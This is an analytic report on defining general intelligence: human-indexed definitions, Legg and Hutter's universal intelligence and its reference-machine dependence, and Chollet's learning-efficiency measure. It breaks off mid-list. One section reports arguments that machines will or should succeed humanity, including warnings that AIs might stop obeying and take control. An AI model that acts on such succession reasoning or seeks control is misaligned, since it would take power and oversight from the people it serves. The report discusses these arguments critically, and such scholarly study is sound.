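# Can general intelligence be defined without reference to human cognition, and would superior machines have a claim to replace us?

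## The question and the terms it needs

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example, and for most of the subject's history they were the only one everyone accepted. Researchers call a machine with the same breadth an artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They usually define how capable it must be by comparison with people, saying that an AGI can do what a human can do.

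But hardly anybody thinks that being human is what makes a thing intelligent. People argue about how clever crows are and what an intelligent alien would be like, and those arguments would make no sense if "intelligent" meant "like us". In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) argues that a definition of intelligence must fit ordinary human beings, or it defines something else, but must not fit only them, or it rules out animal, alien and machine intelligence in advance. Wang compares this with flight, where engineers who confuse the goal of flying with the goal of flying as a bird does will reject good designs for aircraft.

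The first question is whether general intelligence can be defined without reference to human cognition. Researchers have tried to define it using mathematics, tests of how efficiently a system learns, and test batteries from human psychology. In February 2026, four academics argued in *Nature* that generally intelligent machines already exist, according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* The second question is whether machines more intelligent than we are would have a claim to replace us. This question has reached the general press. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) wrote in *Time* that key decisions across global society could soon pass from humans to machines.

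### Narrow and general

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster than any person but can do almost nothing else. Bats hunt in the dark by listening for the echoes of their own calls, an ability that Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, classes as specialised intelligence, along with the navigation of migratory birds. Chess engines beat every human champion. John McCarthy, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, explained in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that the chess programs of his day had only part of a human player's mental equipment and made up for the rest with enormous amounts of calculation.

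A chimpanzee is different because it learns many things it did not know at birth, but people learn far more kinds of thing. *General intelligence*, an article on the Alignment Forum (a site for research on AI safety), treats this gap as what a theory of general intelligence has to explain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person who has watched both can picture a dam with a honeycomb inside it. Humans have also built skyscrapers and discovered special relativity without having an instinct for either.

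Part of the contrast is between having a skill and being able to acquire one. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang proposes to call ability in a single domain "skill" and to reserve "intelligence" for the general capacity by which a system acquires its skills. He points out that students of animal behaviour already make a similar distinction. They attribute what an animal inherits from its species to instinct and what it learns from its own experience to intelligence, regardless of how complicated the behaviour is or how human it looks.

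Generality also changes what a system can do within a single task. The Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol, could plan only over legal moves on the board. *General intelligence* describes a hypothetical general system with the same aim. It might learn that its opponent is human, that humans play worse when short of sleep, and that a phone call in the middle of the night would wake him.

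How well a system performs is therefore separate from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. As Musser (2026) observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (programs that predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate yet general. Evolution gave people skills in walking, throwing and outwitting one another as well as whatever makes them general, so a mind without those skills might be weaker than ours overall but still have great breadth. For that reason, *General intelligence* treats "AGI" and "human-level AI" as different ideas. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

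### Where humans enter a definition

In this report, a definition is *human-independent* if one could state and apply it without mentioning human abilities, tasks or judgements, and *human-indexed* if it uses human abilities or tasks as its standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists several human-indexed definitions, including one under which an AI counts as AGI once it performs every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Human-independent wordings are also easy to find. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy definitions, including Goertzel's "Achieving complex goals in complex environments".

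A definition's wording can mislead, though, about whether it refers to humans. Legg and Hutter's entry for Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other founders of AI research, describes behaviour that suits a system's ends and the demands of its environment, and doesn't mention humans. Wang quotes the same sentence from its beginning, where Newell and Simon say they mean "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". It therefore helps to check for a reference to humans in four places: the level a system has to reach, the tasks, the evidence by which we recognise intelligence, and the account of what intelligence is.

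The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes the question of whether machines think at all from the question of whether their thinking can approach or pass the human level. The second question uses people as a mark on a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a scale from 2023 on which a system is "competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile of skilled adults and "exceptional" at the 99th. Without the skilled adults, one could still score systems on the tasks, but there would be no threshold for how high a score is enough.

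Where that line falls depends on which humans serve as the standard, so a machine could pass by one standard and fail by another. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools.

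Humans can also supply the tasks, or the task weighting, which is the rule for how much each task counts. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The words "outperform humans" make human performance the level to beat. If the definition required only that machines do most economically valuable work well, it would still depend on people, because work has economic value when somebody will pay for it. The human origin of a task can be harder to spot. McCarthy's example is digit span, the length of the string of digits that a child can repeat back. Digit span is useful in a test for children because it correlates well with their other intellectual abilities, but it is trivial for even a very limited computer.

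A definition is less closely tied to humans when they serve only as evidence. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that if a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation, we should accept that it thinks. Many people have taken this as a definition, but Wang points out that Turing offered the test only as a sufficient sign of thinking. Turing granted that a machine might think in a way "very different from what a man does", so a thinking machine could still fail. McCarthy likewise calls the test one-sided, because an intelligent machine might know too little about people to imitate one. Humans also serve as evidence more broadly, as the one familiar case against which everybody checks a proposed definition. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects when researchers go on from there to define AGI as the imitation of humans, which it calls far too limited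 a goal.

The remaining place is intelligence itself, when its definition includes something human. To show how this can happen, Wang describes an agent by its percepts P (what it takes in), internal states S and actions A, each a sequence over time. P, S and A belong to a human, and P′, S′ and A′ to a computer. A definition of artificial intelligence then amounts to a view about which likeness between the two matters.

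- Someone who wants P′ ≈ P, S′ ≈ S and A′ ≈ A wants a model of the brain. A mind with a different inner organisation would not count, however well it performed.
- Someone who drops the condition on S wants human behaviour from any mechanism. This is Turing's test turned into a definition.
- A still looser demand is for similar solutions to particular problems, which leaves open which problems call for intelligence.
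- One can compare functions instead, such as planning or learning, and ask that the machine's mapping from problem to solution resemble the human one.
- Or one can look for a single principle that leads from a whole history of percepts to a whole history of actions, in people and machines alike.

Wang himself looks for a principle, and he defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He started from human intelligence, but his definition doesn't refer to it.

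Some accounts define intelligence by reference to an observer's judgement rather than a brain. Klotz treats intelligence as a "thick evaluation", meaning that to call a system intelligent is to judge how it copes with particular situations, not to report a capacity it has independently of them. Definitions based on goals may also depend on an observer. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", but Matuschak, in *Rich Sutton*, summarises a note in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton worries about the word "goals". It is unclear, for example, whether a thermostat has one. Sutton borrows an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system that way. The observer has usually been human so far, but need not be.

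A definition of general intelligence can refer to humans in some parts and not in others. Burnell and colleagues take ten faculties from research on human cognition, including attention and social cognition, and propose measuring where a system falls in the distribution of human scores for each. Their proposal therefore relies on humans for both the tasks and the level of performance. They do not require the system to use any particular mechanism, and they think machines will likely turn out to have cognitive processes that humans lack.

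McCarthy's definition, by contrast, mentions neither a human level nor human tasks. But when he asked himself whether there is a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't relate it to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Until somebody can, even a definition that doesn't mention humans has to be checked against their example.

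### What "replace" could mean

A simple argument that superior machines should replace us is that they are more intelligent. Sutton set out a longer argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and that there is no consensus about how to run the world. He argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable.

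The four steps and their conclusion are all predictions. Patel accepted them, then spent the rest of the conversation on how people might steer the change towards a good outcome. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* essay about Sutton, which presents his view of what should happen as a question: if AI becomes smarter than people, and can then be more powerful, why shouldn't it be? Turning that question into an argument requires a premise about value, such as that greater intelligence gives its owner a right to power.

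Whether intelligence brings power is a separate question. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get other people to cooperate. Its example of cleverness without power is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

"Replace" has at least three meanings here. One is *substitution*, in which machines do the tasks that humans used to do. Wang notes that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress with an "employment test", based on the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Machines could pass the whole test while people still owned them and made the laws.

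*Takeover* means machines displacing humans from control or from existence, whether or not this is right. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has collected warnings about it. Richard Ngo wrote in 2020 that AIs will become more capable than us at the kinds of task by which we keep control, and that if they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Joe Carlsmith wrote that "chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." Others expect takeover with something closer to resignation. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI lab who expected a machine to rule permanently, and benevolently if all went well. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

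*Justified succession* is the claim that machines ought to take humanity's place. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who says that people who hold this view regard AI as "our rightful heir", think it wrong to keep the machines down, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres, who opposes the idea, argues that the label "AI successionism" covers too few people, because many others want posthumans to replace our species but insist that the posthumans be transformed versions of ourselves.

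Someone can hold the view in either of these senses without holding it in the other. The lab employee expected a takeover without wanting one, and another person could believe that machines should inherit the world but expect governments to prevent it.

### A scale for both

If superior intelligence is supposed to give machines a claim to our place, we need a definition of intelligence that lets us compare humans and machines on the same scale. Substitution doesn't require that comparison, since a machine that replaces a typist only has to type well enough.

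A human-indexed scale may not distinguish between machines that surpass all humans, which are the machines the argument is about. Burnell and colleagues score a system by the percentage of people it outperforms. Once it outperforms everyone in the sample, its score stays at 100 however much it improves. Abilities that no human has may not be on the scale at all. A human-independent scale has no such ceiling, but somebody still has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts, and those decisions affect the ranking. For example, bats would rank above humans if catching moths in the dark counted for enough.

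Wang argues that the idea of superintelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines will very probably become more intelligent than we are, because their set keeps growing while ours stays roughly the same. If intelligence is instead a set of principles of thought, people must understand those principles before they can build a machine that has it. The machine may then outperform us on many problems, but it follows laws we already know, and Wang sees no possibility of a higher kind of mind that we could not comprehend.

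## Universal intelligence: Legg and Hutter's mathematical definition

The most thorough attempt to define intelligence without reference to humans is an equation. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted one number that would apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a chatbot, whatever its senses or body. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines that number as an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

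They nevertheless started from people, taking ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and looking for what these had in common. Each describes an individual dealing with something outside itself. Most tie intelligence to success, which implies a goal, though they leave open what the goal is. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual doesn't fully know its environment in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out reasoning, planning and other capacities that psychologists often list, because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Capacities that humans lack might have the same effect.

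### Agents, environments and rewards

The equation describes an agent, π, and an environment, μ, that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. An agent is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the whole history so far. An environment is likewise a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. The agent's inner workings don't matter, so it could be a program or a person pressing keys.

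Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the coins on the table are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent player will notice the bias after a while and change the guess.

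The reward takes the place of a stated goal. A trainer can't explain a task in words to a dog, or to an arbitrary machine, but can reward it for doing well. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, and each environment determines what earns it.

An agent's score in one environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent soon earns 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds they have about 90 and 36, but after 1,000 they have about 900 and 936. Discounting later rewards at a fixed rate would settle the ranking, but the choice of rate would be arbitrary, and at 5 per cent a round an agent would have little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments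 whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter also require that a computer program could calculate the environment's probabilities. Coin tosses qualify, because a program can assign heads a probability of one half even though it cannot predict the next toss. Some environments outside this set have no finite description, so nobody could use them in a test. Legg and Hutter add that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense. They use E for the set of all environments that meet their requirements.

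### Complexity and the formula

Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, K, to weight the environments. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. Printing a long irregular string usually takes a program about as long as the string itself. An environment's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

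Program length depends on the language. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure all lengths on it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment of complexity K has the weight 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent, Υ(π), is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum Σ runs over every environment μ in E. Each term is the agent's expected reward in that environment multiplied by the environment's weight.

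Legg and Hutter work out how some simple agents would compare. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, because such a table helps in a great many environments. The crude learner would still fail in an environment that rewards an agent only for switching between "up" and "down", since it doesn't consider its own previous action. An agent that remembers its last two actions would succeed there.

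AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, scores highest on the scale, but no computer can run it. AIXI considers every environment that could have produced its history so far, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it fits that history, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

### Why some environments must count for more

Some environments have to count for more than others because E has infinitely many members. Equal positive weights, however small, would add up to infinity, and weights of zero would make every score zero.

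Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Dominance therefore can't be used to rank agents without weights. If two agents' scores differ, they must act differently after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history and then give full reward forever after one agent's action and none after the other's, so even a very poor agent outscores any given rival in some environment.

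Problems in a finite set can be given equal weights, but then the no-free-lunch theorem applies: averaged equally over all possible problems of a given type, no algorithm does better than any other. Predicting the next bit of a sequence shows why. There are eight sequences of three bits. One predictor always bets that the next bit will match the previous one, and another bets that it will differ. Each predicts the second and third bits of every sequence, so each makes sixteen predictions.

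The repeater gets both bits right on 000 and 111, both wrong on 010 and 101, and one right on each of the other four, for a total of eight. The other predictor is right exactly where the repeater is wrong, so it also gets eight. The same holds for longer sequences and cleverer methods. After a thousand 1s in a row, as many of the possible sequences continue with 0 as with 1, so either guess is right in half of them. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (Schurz, 2016) describes the theorem as a radical version of David Hume's scepticism about learning from experience.

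Some critics argue that the no free lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has since used it to argue that humans don't have general intelligence either. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight environments equally. Other defenders add that equal weighting is a bizarre assumption about the world. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that under equal weighting, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

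The reply is correct, but it doesn't justify the particular weights that Legg and Hutter chose. David Wolpert, who proved some of the original theorems, stresses that they aren't only about equal weights. A prior is a set of weights assigned before seeing any data, and 2^(−K) is one example. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert writes that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" that favour one learning algorithm over another as the reverse.

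### What happens when the reference machine changes

Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. A has complexity 1 and B has complexity 3 on reference machine U, so their weights are 0.5 and 0.125. Machine U′ has a short built-in command for B and none for A, which swaps the two complexities.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total on U | Total on U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
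| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent 1's total on U is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.475, nearly twice agent 2's. The ranking reverses on U′, although the agents and their rewards are unchanged.

Jan Leike and Hutter showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. They used a slightly wider class of environments than the 2007 paper and discounted later rewards, but otherwise kept the measure as it was. They proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as you like. They also proved that AIXI, which gets the top score on its own reference machine, scores almost 0 on another machine where other agents score almost 1.

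The proof about AIXI uses an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and full reward forever after any other first action. This environment gets a weight of 0.999, and all environments share the remaining 0.001 in their old proportions. Every environment still has some weight, so the new measure is as universal as the old one. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

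To favour a do-nothing agent, Leike and Hutter use an environment that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives no reward ever again. With enough weight on that environment, doing nothing is close to the best policy. The same weights can make AIXI itself perform badly. If AIXI starts with them, it does nothing for as long as that brings even a little reward. It never learns that acting would not end its rewards, because doing nothing gives it no evidence either way. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective".

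### How far the defenders' replies go

Defenders can appeal to the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs once it has a translator, so switching machines changes any string's complexity by at most the length of a translator. Leike and Hutter note that, for pure prediction, switching machines changes the total number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence only by a constant, which matters less as the sequence gets longer. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it may fall into a trap it cannot leave or never explore enough to correct its first assumptions.

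The theorem doesn't guarantee much about rankings either. If complexities can shift by up to c bits, each weight can grow or shrink by a factor of up to 2^c, and so can each agent's score. A ranking is certain to stay the same only if one score is more than 2^(2c) times the other. In the example c is 2, so agent 1's score would have to be more than 16 times agent 2's, but it is 1.9 times. For a translator of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, the factor would be 2^200.

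Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a different reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They suggested choosing a small one, with few internal states and symbols. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and they reported that their ranking of simple agents wasn't particularly sensitive to the choice.

Leike and Hutter's result doesn't refute this expectation, because they consider the machines in their proofs unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by giving each machine a probability based on how briefly other machines can simulate it, but no stable set of such probabilities exists.

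Another proposal is to accept only machines that have short translators to and from a standard one. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the standard. Their figures also show that this rule would still admit some bad machines. One of their constructions makes AIXI follow a fixed policy as long as the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. A ten-bit translator is enough to run the standard machine's programs on the machine built this way. A translator in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine and the fixed policy, and a policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

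The worst reversals in ranking therefore require contrived reference machines, but two reasonable ones could still rank closely matched agents differently, and no theorem rules that out.

### Why simplicity?

Even if everybody agreed on a machine, one could ask why simple environments should count for more. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They support it with an example from IQ tests. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. Test-makers mark 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that people consider using Occam's razor intelligent.

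Legg and Hutter want to reward agents, on average, for acting on the patterns they spot, even if this sometimes ends badly. In one of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has settled on yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive, but only by luck.

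In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the appeal to Occam's razor. They call the word "simplicity" rather vague and observe that people interpret it very differently. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, scientists find both simple things, such as elementary particles, and complex things, such as the galaxies those particles form.

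Their complaint about vagueness isn't quite fair to Legg and Hutter, since K is precise once the machine is fixed. Their point about foundations is harder to answer. Nearly all long strings are almost incompressible, so simple ones are rare. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues for Occam's razor on the grounds that a preference for low complexity is sufficient for learning on data that have low complexity. This doesn't settle whether the world supplies such data.

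Lattimore and Hutter argue that problems without structure are no more interesting than predicting coin flips. That is a good reason to ignore them, since no agent can do well on them except by luck. But agents differ in how well they do on structured problems, and their argument doesn't determine how to weight those problems against each other.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that a preference for simplicity allows an algorithm to beat random guessing on average, but they call the result "extremely weak". One of their examples uses the sixteen four-bit strings from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. The first eight labels are all zero, so a learner that sees only those and prefers the simplest rule will choose "always zero" and be wrong about the other eight. If the labels it saw were chosen at random, it would very probably find the right rule.

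Dominitz and Manski also point out that averaging with weights is only one way to choose under uncertainty. Another is *maximin*, which ranks options by their worst outcomes. In the two-environment example, agent 2 ranks higher because its worst reward is 0.3 and agent 1's is 0.2. *Minimax regret* ranks options by the furthest each can fall short of the best one available. The agents tie on this criterion, since agent 1 falls 0.6 short in B and agent 2 falls 0.6 short in A. Decision theory doesn't establish any of these criteria as the most intelligent.

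However, neither alternative would work for Legg and Hutter's set of environments. It includes one that never gives any reward, so every agent's worst case is zero. It also includes environments that reward only entering a long code, and for every agent there is a code it will almost certainly miss, so every agent's greatest regret is as large as possible. In a set this wide, only weighting the environments can distinguish between agents.

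### General relative to what?

In January 2026 *The Relativity of AGI* concluded more broadly that no system is an AGI in itself. The paper defines AGI as a relation among an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. It sets out nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from earlier tasks, and robustness. An agent satisfies breadth, for instance, if its probability of scoring below a fixed threshold on a task drawn from the distribution is no higher than a fixed limit.

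Whether an agent counts as AGI depends on the probability distribution over tasks, as a simple example proves. Suppose an agent does well on one task and badly on another, and the pass mark lies between its two scores. The agent passes if all the probability is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second. By the same reasoning, an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution is its score on its worst task.

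This is true but doesn't show much, because the distribution was part of the definition from the start. It also leaves open whether one distribution might be the right one, and Legg and Hutter proposed 2^(−K) as that distribution. Leike and Hutter's result is more damaging because it shows that 2^(−K) is a different distribution for each reference machine.

*The Relativity of AGI* also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can destroy an agent's generality, but its proof needs a larger change. If the definition tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks, the proof moves more than 5 per cent of the probability onto a task that the agent fails. A smaller change would be enough only for an agent that already fails on nearly 5 per cent.

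Wang makes limited resources part of what intelligence is, but Legg and Hutter consider such additions either superfluous or wrong. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would therefore count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter confirm that an agent can score near the maximum by using a table of AIXI's early actions. François Chollet raises a related objection to measuring skill alone, that stored knowledge can produce skill without intelligence.

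### Whether humans have gone

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Finding an environment's complexity requires ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so any practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time.

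José Hernández-Orallo had already built a similar test using letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). It gave plausible results for humans, but it only covers predicting letters and filling in missing ones, whereas universal intelligence also covers acting. Nobody knows how humans would score on the full measure. Legg and Hutter thought humans might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

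The definition allows this result, which is a sign of how little it depends on us. The formula contains no human level and no list of human tasks, and it doesn't require the agent to think in any particular way. Humans contributed evidence through psychologists' definitions and IQ tests, but one can state the formula without mentioning humans, so by this report's standard the definition is human-independent.

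But Legg and Hutter also say that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". This is harder to accept, because the formula gives no ranking until somebody picks a reference machine, and that choice can alter which of two agents is more intelligent. People also chose the length of the metre, but changing it would never alter which of two planks is longer.

The choice of machine also affects which goals count. Each environment's program includes the rule for giving rewards, so an environment that rewards keeping warm and one that rewards keeping cool may have different weights. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe has no built-in reward, and that a more accurate model would include a separate system to interpret events and give out rewards. Nobody has to pick a reward for the formula, because E contains every computable way of rewarding an agent, but somebody designing a real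 test would have to decide which ones to include. An agent that ignored the reward and skilfully pursued some purpose of its own would score badly under both the formula and the test.

Anyone who claims that a machine is more intelligent than humans on this measure therefore has to name a reference machine and justify the choice. They could choose one for its small number of states and symbols, without referring to people, but they would still have to explain why that kind of smallness matters. If they choose one because it ranks chess computers, dogs and people in the order we expect, they are using human judgement as the standard.

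## Chollet's definition by learning efficiency and the ARC-AGI tests

Universal intelligence depends only on how much reward an agent collects, so a vast table of stored answers could score near the maximum. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the computer scientist François Chollet (2019) argues that stored answers give a system skill but not intelligence. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much skill a system gains on new tasks from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of leaving humans out of the definition, writing that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

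### How to buy skill

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is intelligent, because she wasn't born knowing chess and must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have put the skill there. Chollet considers a program written to solve one kind of IQ puzzle no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The engineer who wrote it did the thinking and could do it again for a different puzzle, but the program couldn't. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) applies the same reasoning to animals, whose built-in skills come from natural selection.

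Training data can also produce skill. Chollet imagines a table that stores situations with the right response to each and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough examples, it could play any video game well, but it would never get better at handling situations unlike its examples. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the game Dota 2. Once the public could play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

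A fair measure must therefore account for what a system knew at the start and the experience it has learned from since. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise solve them in advance and build in the answers.

### The formula

In Chollet's account, an intelligent system trains on a task and generates a *skill program*, a fixed procedure for doing that task. He attributes skill to the program and intelligence to the system that generated it. Each task is given a skill threshold, θ, and the solution is the shortest program that reaches it. Chollet expresses three quantities as fractions of that program's length.

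- *Priors*, P, are the part of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies.
- *Experience*, E, is the relevant information in the training that is still new to the system. If a slow learner needs the same lesson six times, all six count.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the part of the solution that is missing from both the starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly in training. If that program also copes with whatever comes afterwards, GD is zero, because the task required no adaptation.

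A system's intelligence over a *scope*, or chosen set of tasks, is then:

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here ω is the value somebody places on the task. The sum Σ runs over the courses of training C that bring the system up to the threshold, and p(C) is the probability of each course.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on one task, each through a course of training with probability 1, and ω × θ is 1. Both start with priors of P = 0.2, and the generalization difficulty, GD, is 0.5. The fast learner needs experience of E = 0.3, so it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The slow learner goes through the same lessons six times, so its E is 1.8 and it scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25. A third system, whose developers built in the whole solution, performs equally well but scores 0 because its GD is 0.

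Program length here again means Kolmogorov complexity. As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate an exact score, and choosing a different reference machine can change a ranking.

The formula counts relevant knowledge against a learner, which not everybody would accept. Suppose a physicist and a novice learn a new branch of physics equally fast from the same lectures. The physicist gets the lower score, because relevant knowledge raises P and tends to lower GD. Chollet intends this, since knowledge can stand in for the ability he wants to isolate. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and says that others may be valid too.

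### Why human tasks?

Chollet's argument for a human scope begins with the no-free-lunch theorem. Because the theorem averages over every possible problem, it implies that a good learner must be suited to some range of them. Chollet grants that our universe presents only some of the possible problems. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether one ability could work on every problem in our universe, or whether humans have that ability.

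He thinks they don't, and compares intelligence with physical fitness. If people took tests in running, swimming and throwing a basketball, their results would correlate, much as scores on different mental tests do. But even a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus. Human minds have similar limits. People can find nearly the shortest route through a few points by eye, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at packing shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three, and effectively unable to do it in four.

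If even human intelligence covers only some tasks, a measure of intelligence has to specify which tasks it applies to. Chollet calls the value of one set of tasks over another "entirely subjective". He chooses human tasks because he thinks they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present.

This argument supports limiting the scope of tasks better than it supports limiting it to human tasks. A researcher could put an octopus's tasks into the same formula. Chollet agrees that intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value, so he considers a human scope necessary for practical reasons. He also observes that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in animals, and even in other cultures, and that they don't see the octopus's complex and adaptable camouflage as intelligent. A test of human tasks would keep that bias.

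Chollet's formula doesn't refer to humans, but it leaves the scope, the values and the thresholds to be specified, and he specifies them using human tasks. This affects what he can say about superior machines. He allows that a machine might learn human tasks more efficiently than we do, or learn a broader range of tasks, and says that it would then have intelligence beyond ours. But he also holds that two systems can be compared only on tasks that both can learn, so his measure can't rank the machine against us on the rest.

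### Core knowledge

Every learner needs some assumptions to start from, and a comparison is easier to interpret if the learners start from similar ones. Chollet takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know from birth. It has four parts:

- objects hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other by contact;
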